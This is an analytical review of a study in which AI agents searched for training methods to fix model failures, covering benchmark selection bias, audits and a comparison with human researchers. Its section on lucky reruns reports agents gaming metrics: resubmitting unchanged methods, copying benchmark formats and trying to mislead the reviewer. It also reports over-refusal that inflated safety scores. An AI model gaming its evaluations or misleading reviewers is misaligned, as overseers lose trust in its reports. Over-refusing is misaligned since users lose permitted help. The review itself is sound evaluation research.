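Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is too high. To estimate the bias roughly, suppose 150 equally good methods each raise three 200-item benchmarks from 50% to 80%. Each method's closed share then has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 150 would score about 9 points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and share the same test items. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the visible gain for most of the ten failures.

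For all ten failures, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If training had no real effect, this would happen about one time in a thousand. Chen and colleagues plot the sizes of these gains without giving numbers, so the evidence that some of each gain survives is much stronger than the evidence about how much survives.

They took the three methods with the highest visible scores and reported the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, which was not always the one with the highest visible score. This makes the held-out benchmark part of the selection, but the resulting bias is small, at most about 3 points for three equally good methods on 200 items. The tests on larger models used the same held-out benchmark, and the gains persisted. In four of the ten cases the larger model came from a different family, so these methods transferred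 better than the optimized toxicity prompts did. One reason may be that most of the methods generate their training data from the model being trained, whereas Marchenko and Somov transferred their prompts unchanged.

### What the audits found

The multi-turn audits were the only evaluation not used to choose the winner. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke the failure. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The winning methods improved the rating for almost every failure and conversation length.

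For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues report scores from 100 three-turn audits per method, which lets readers estimate how much of the measured improvement persists in the audits. They also audited a method from the middle of each ranking.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed on visible benchmarks | 82% | 79% |
| Audit rating, untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
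| Audit rating, middle-ranked method | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Audit rating, winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Gap closed on the audit | 28% | 86% |
| Audit gap closed ÷ visible gap closed | 0.34 | 1.09 |

The whole gain on prompt injection seems to have survived, but only about a third of the gain on deception did. The deception figure is rough. If the untrained model's rating is about as uncertain as the winner's, the share of the gap closed on the audit could be from 14% to 41%.

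The audit also uses a different scale, because it scores each conversation by its worst moment. Suppose a model lies in 60% of its turns and training cuts that by 82%, to 11%. Over three independent turns, the chance of at least one lie falls from 94% to 29%, a 69% reduction. Scoring the worst moment could therefore explain some of the shortfall on deception, but probably not most of it.

A more likely explanation is that the winning method trained the model on material similar to the visible tests. All three visible deception benchmarks are parts of MASK, which puts a model under pressure to contradict something it believes. The agent's write-up names MASK and describes training on pressured questions, passages to continue and false premises. These closely resemble MASK's three parts, but an auditor who invents a new situation can apply pressure in other ways.

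The middle-ranked methods did almost as well on the audits as the winners, which had much higher visible scores but did only 0.4 points better on prompt injection and no better on deception. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including a limit to what models can learn from these benchmarks and a limit to how safe such small models can become, and say that four methods per failure are too few to decide. Whatever the explanation, most of the improvement on the audits seems to come from finding a reasonable method rather than from picking the best of 150.

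The visible score did not predict the audit results in another experiment, where the agents could train only methods that a judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the visible gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary search at a similar stage, but on the audit it was worse than the winner of the ordinary search and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, both searches closed 41% of the visible gap, but the surprising method was far safer on the audit.

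### A held-out benchmark that gave the wrong answer

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, the mechanism was lying under pressure, and they would have treated lying on instruction as a separate problem. This is a sensible way to test whether a fix works on new material, but it keeps the held-out test close to the training target. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test is a different part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing, so any flaw in how that benchmark defines or scores the failure probably affects both the visible and held-out results.

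An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how misleading a single held-out benchmark can be. They let a team of agents see its score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, then tested the team's winning method on three others.

| Benchmark | Role | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Selecting score | 70.9% |
| InjecAgent | Held-out benchmark in the main study | 69.4% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Not used in this search | 2.0% |
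| Tensor Trust, extraction | Not used in this search | −11.9% |

On InjecAgent, 98% of the gain remained, but none remained on the other two benchmarks, which come from a game in which players attack each other's prompts. InjecAgent looks like a demanding check because it has a different format and involves an agent using tools, but a developer who had used it alone would have concluded that nearly all of the gain remained.

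Methods optimized on a single jailbreak benchmark also had little effect on benchmarks the agents had not seen. Each of three teams of eight agents optimized one benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on it. On three refusal benchmarks that a team had not seen, its winning method changed scores by an average within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using several visible benchmarks in the main study evidently helped, because a method then had to work on all of them.

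A second benchmark replaces the test items and sometimes the scorer, but it still tests a situation that researchers already associate with the failure. It also tends to be well known. Claude Opus 4.8 had probably read about StrongREJECT and InjecAgent before the study, though it never saw their items during the search. The Petri audits vary the situation more, but their instructions still specify the behaviour that the benchmarks measure, and Chen and colleagues report no human ratings of the conversations.

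*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance decide whether a method works. But that only helps if the benchmarks are accurate, and relying on InjecAgent in the prompt-injection experiment would have created this kind of false confidence.

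### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

On deception, the agents tried 162 methods and received a score after each one, while people contributed six ideas and got no feedback. Even if human and agent ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 162 would be expected to beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations. Part of that advantage is real, since a longer search finds better methods, but it is weak evidence about who has better ideas. The agents were also more likely to benefit from luck, because Chen and colleagues trained each human idea with three random seeds, which reduces the effect of a lucky run.

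Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. For deception, it compares 85% for the agents, an average of the best methods from several searches, with 20% for the researchers, an average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best with the best gives 82% for the agents and 68% for the researchers. The agents' lead was much wider on jailbreaks, at 67% against 10%. On sycophancy, it was 26% against 12%.

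The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, and they were ahead from the start only on reward hacking. Chen and colleagues don't treat these results as a direct comparison between agents and humans. A fairer comparison would either let the human researchers revise their ideas after seeing scores or compare their ideas with an equal number of the agents' first proposals. It would then measure the best idea from each side on a test that neither had used.

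### Lucky reruns and extra refusals

After the searches, a monitor checked the agents' transcripts for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which accurately describes the winner's curse. In ten attempts the agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the 39 became a reported winner.

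The monitor may have missed some cases, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. People can also miss such cases. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a similar project in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric.

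Refusing more requests is a simpler way to raise the score and requires no deception. In two further searches, twelve agents spent a week improving much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, on ten kinds of harm at once. Petri itself provided the score used for selection. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version closed 48% of the gap by a similar measure, but it was disqualified for refusing too many harmless requests. The best accepted version closed 22%. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had failed the refusal check.

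Even the accepted winners were borderline on refusals. A version passed unless its refusal rating was significantly above the limit, and the 72-billion-parameter winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When agents submit hundreds of versions, the winner is likely to have been lucky on both this check and the safety score, so some of the accepted gain may still come from extra refusals.

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data for a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 datasets closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had used this audit to choose its dataset, and Chen and colleagues report no separate measurement, so it is unclear how much of the 65% would remain in one.
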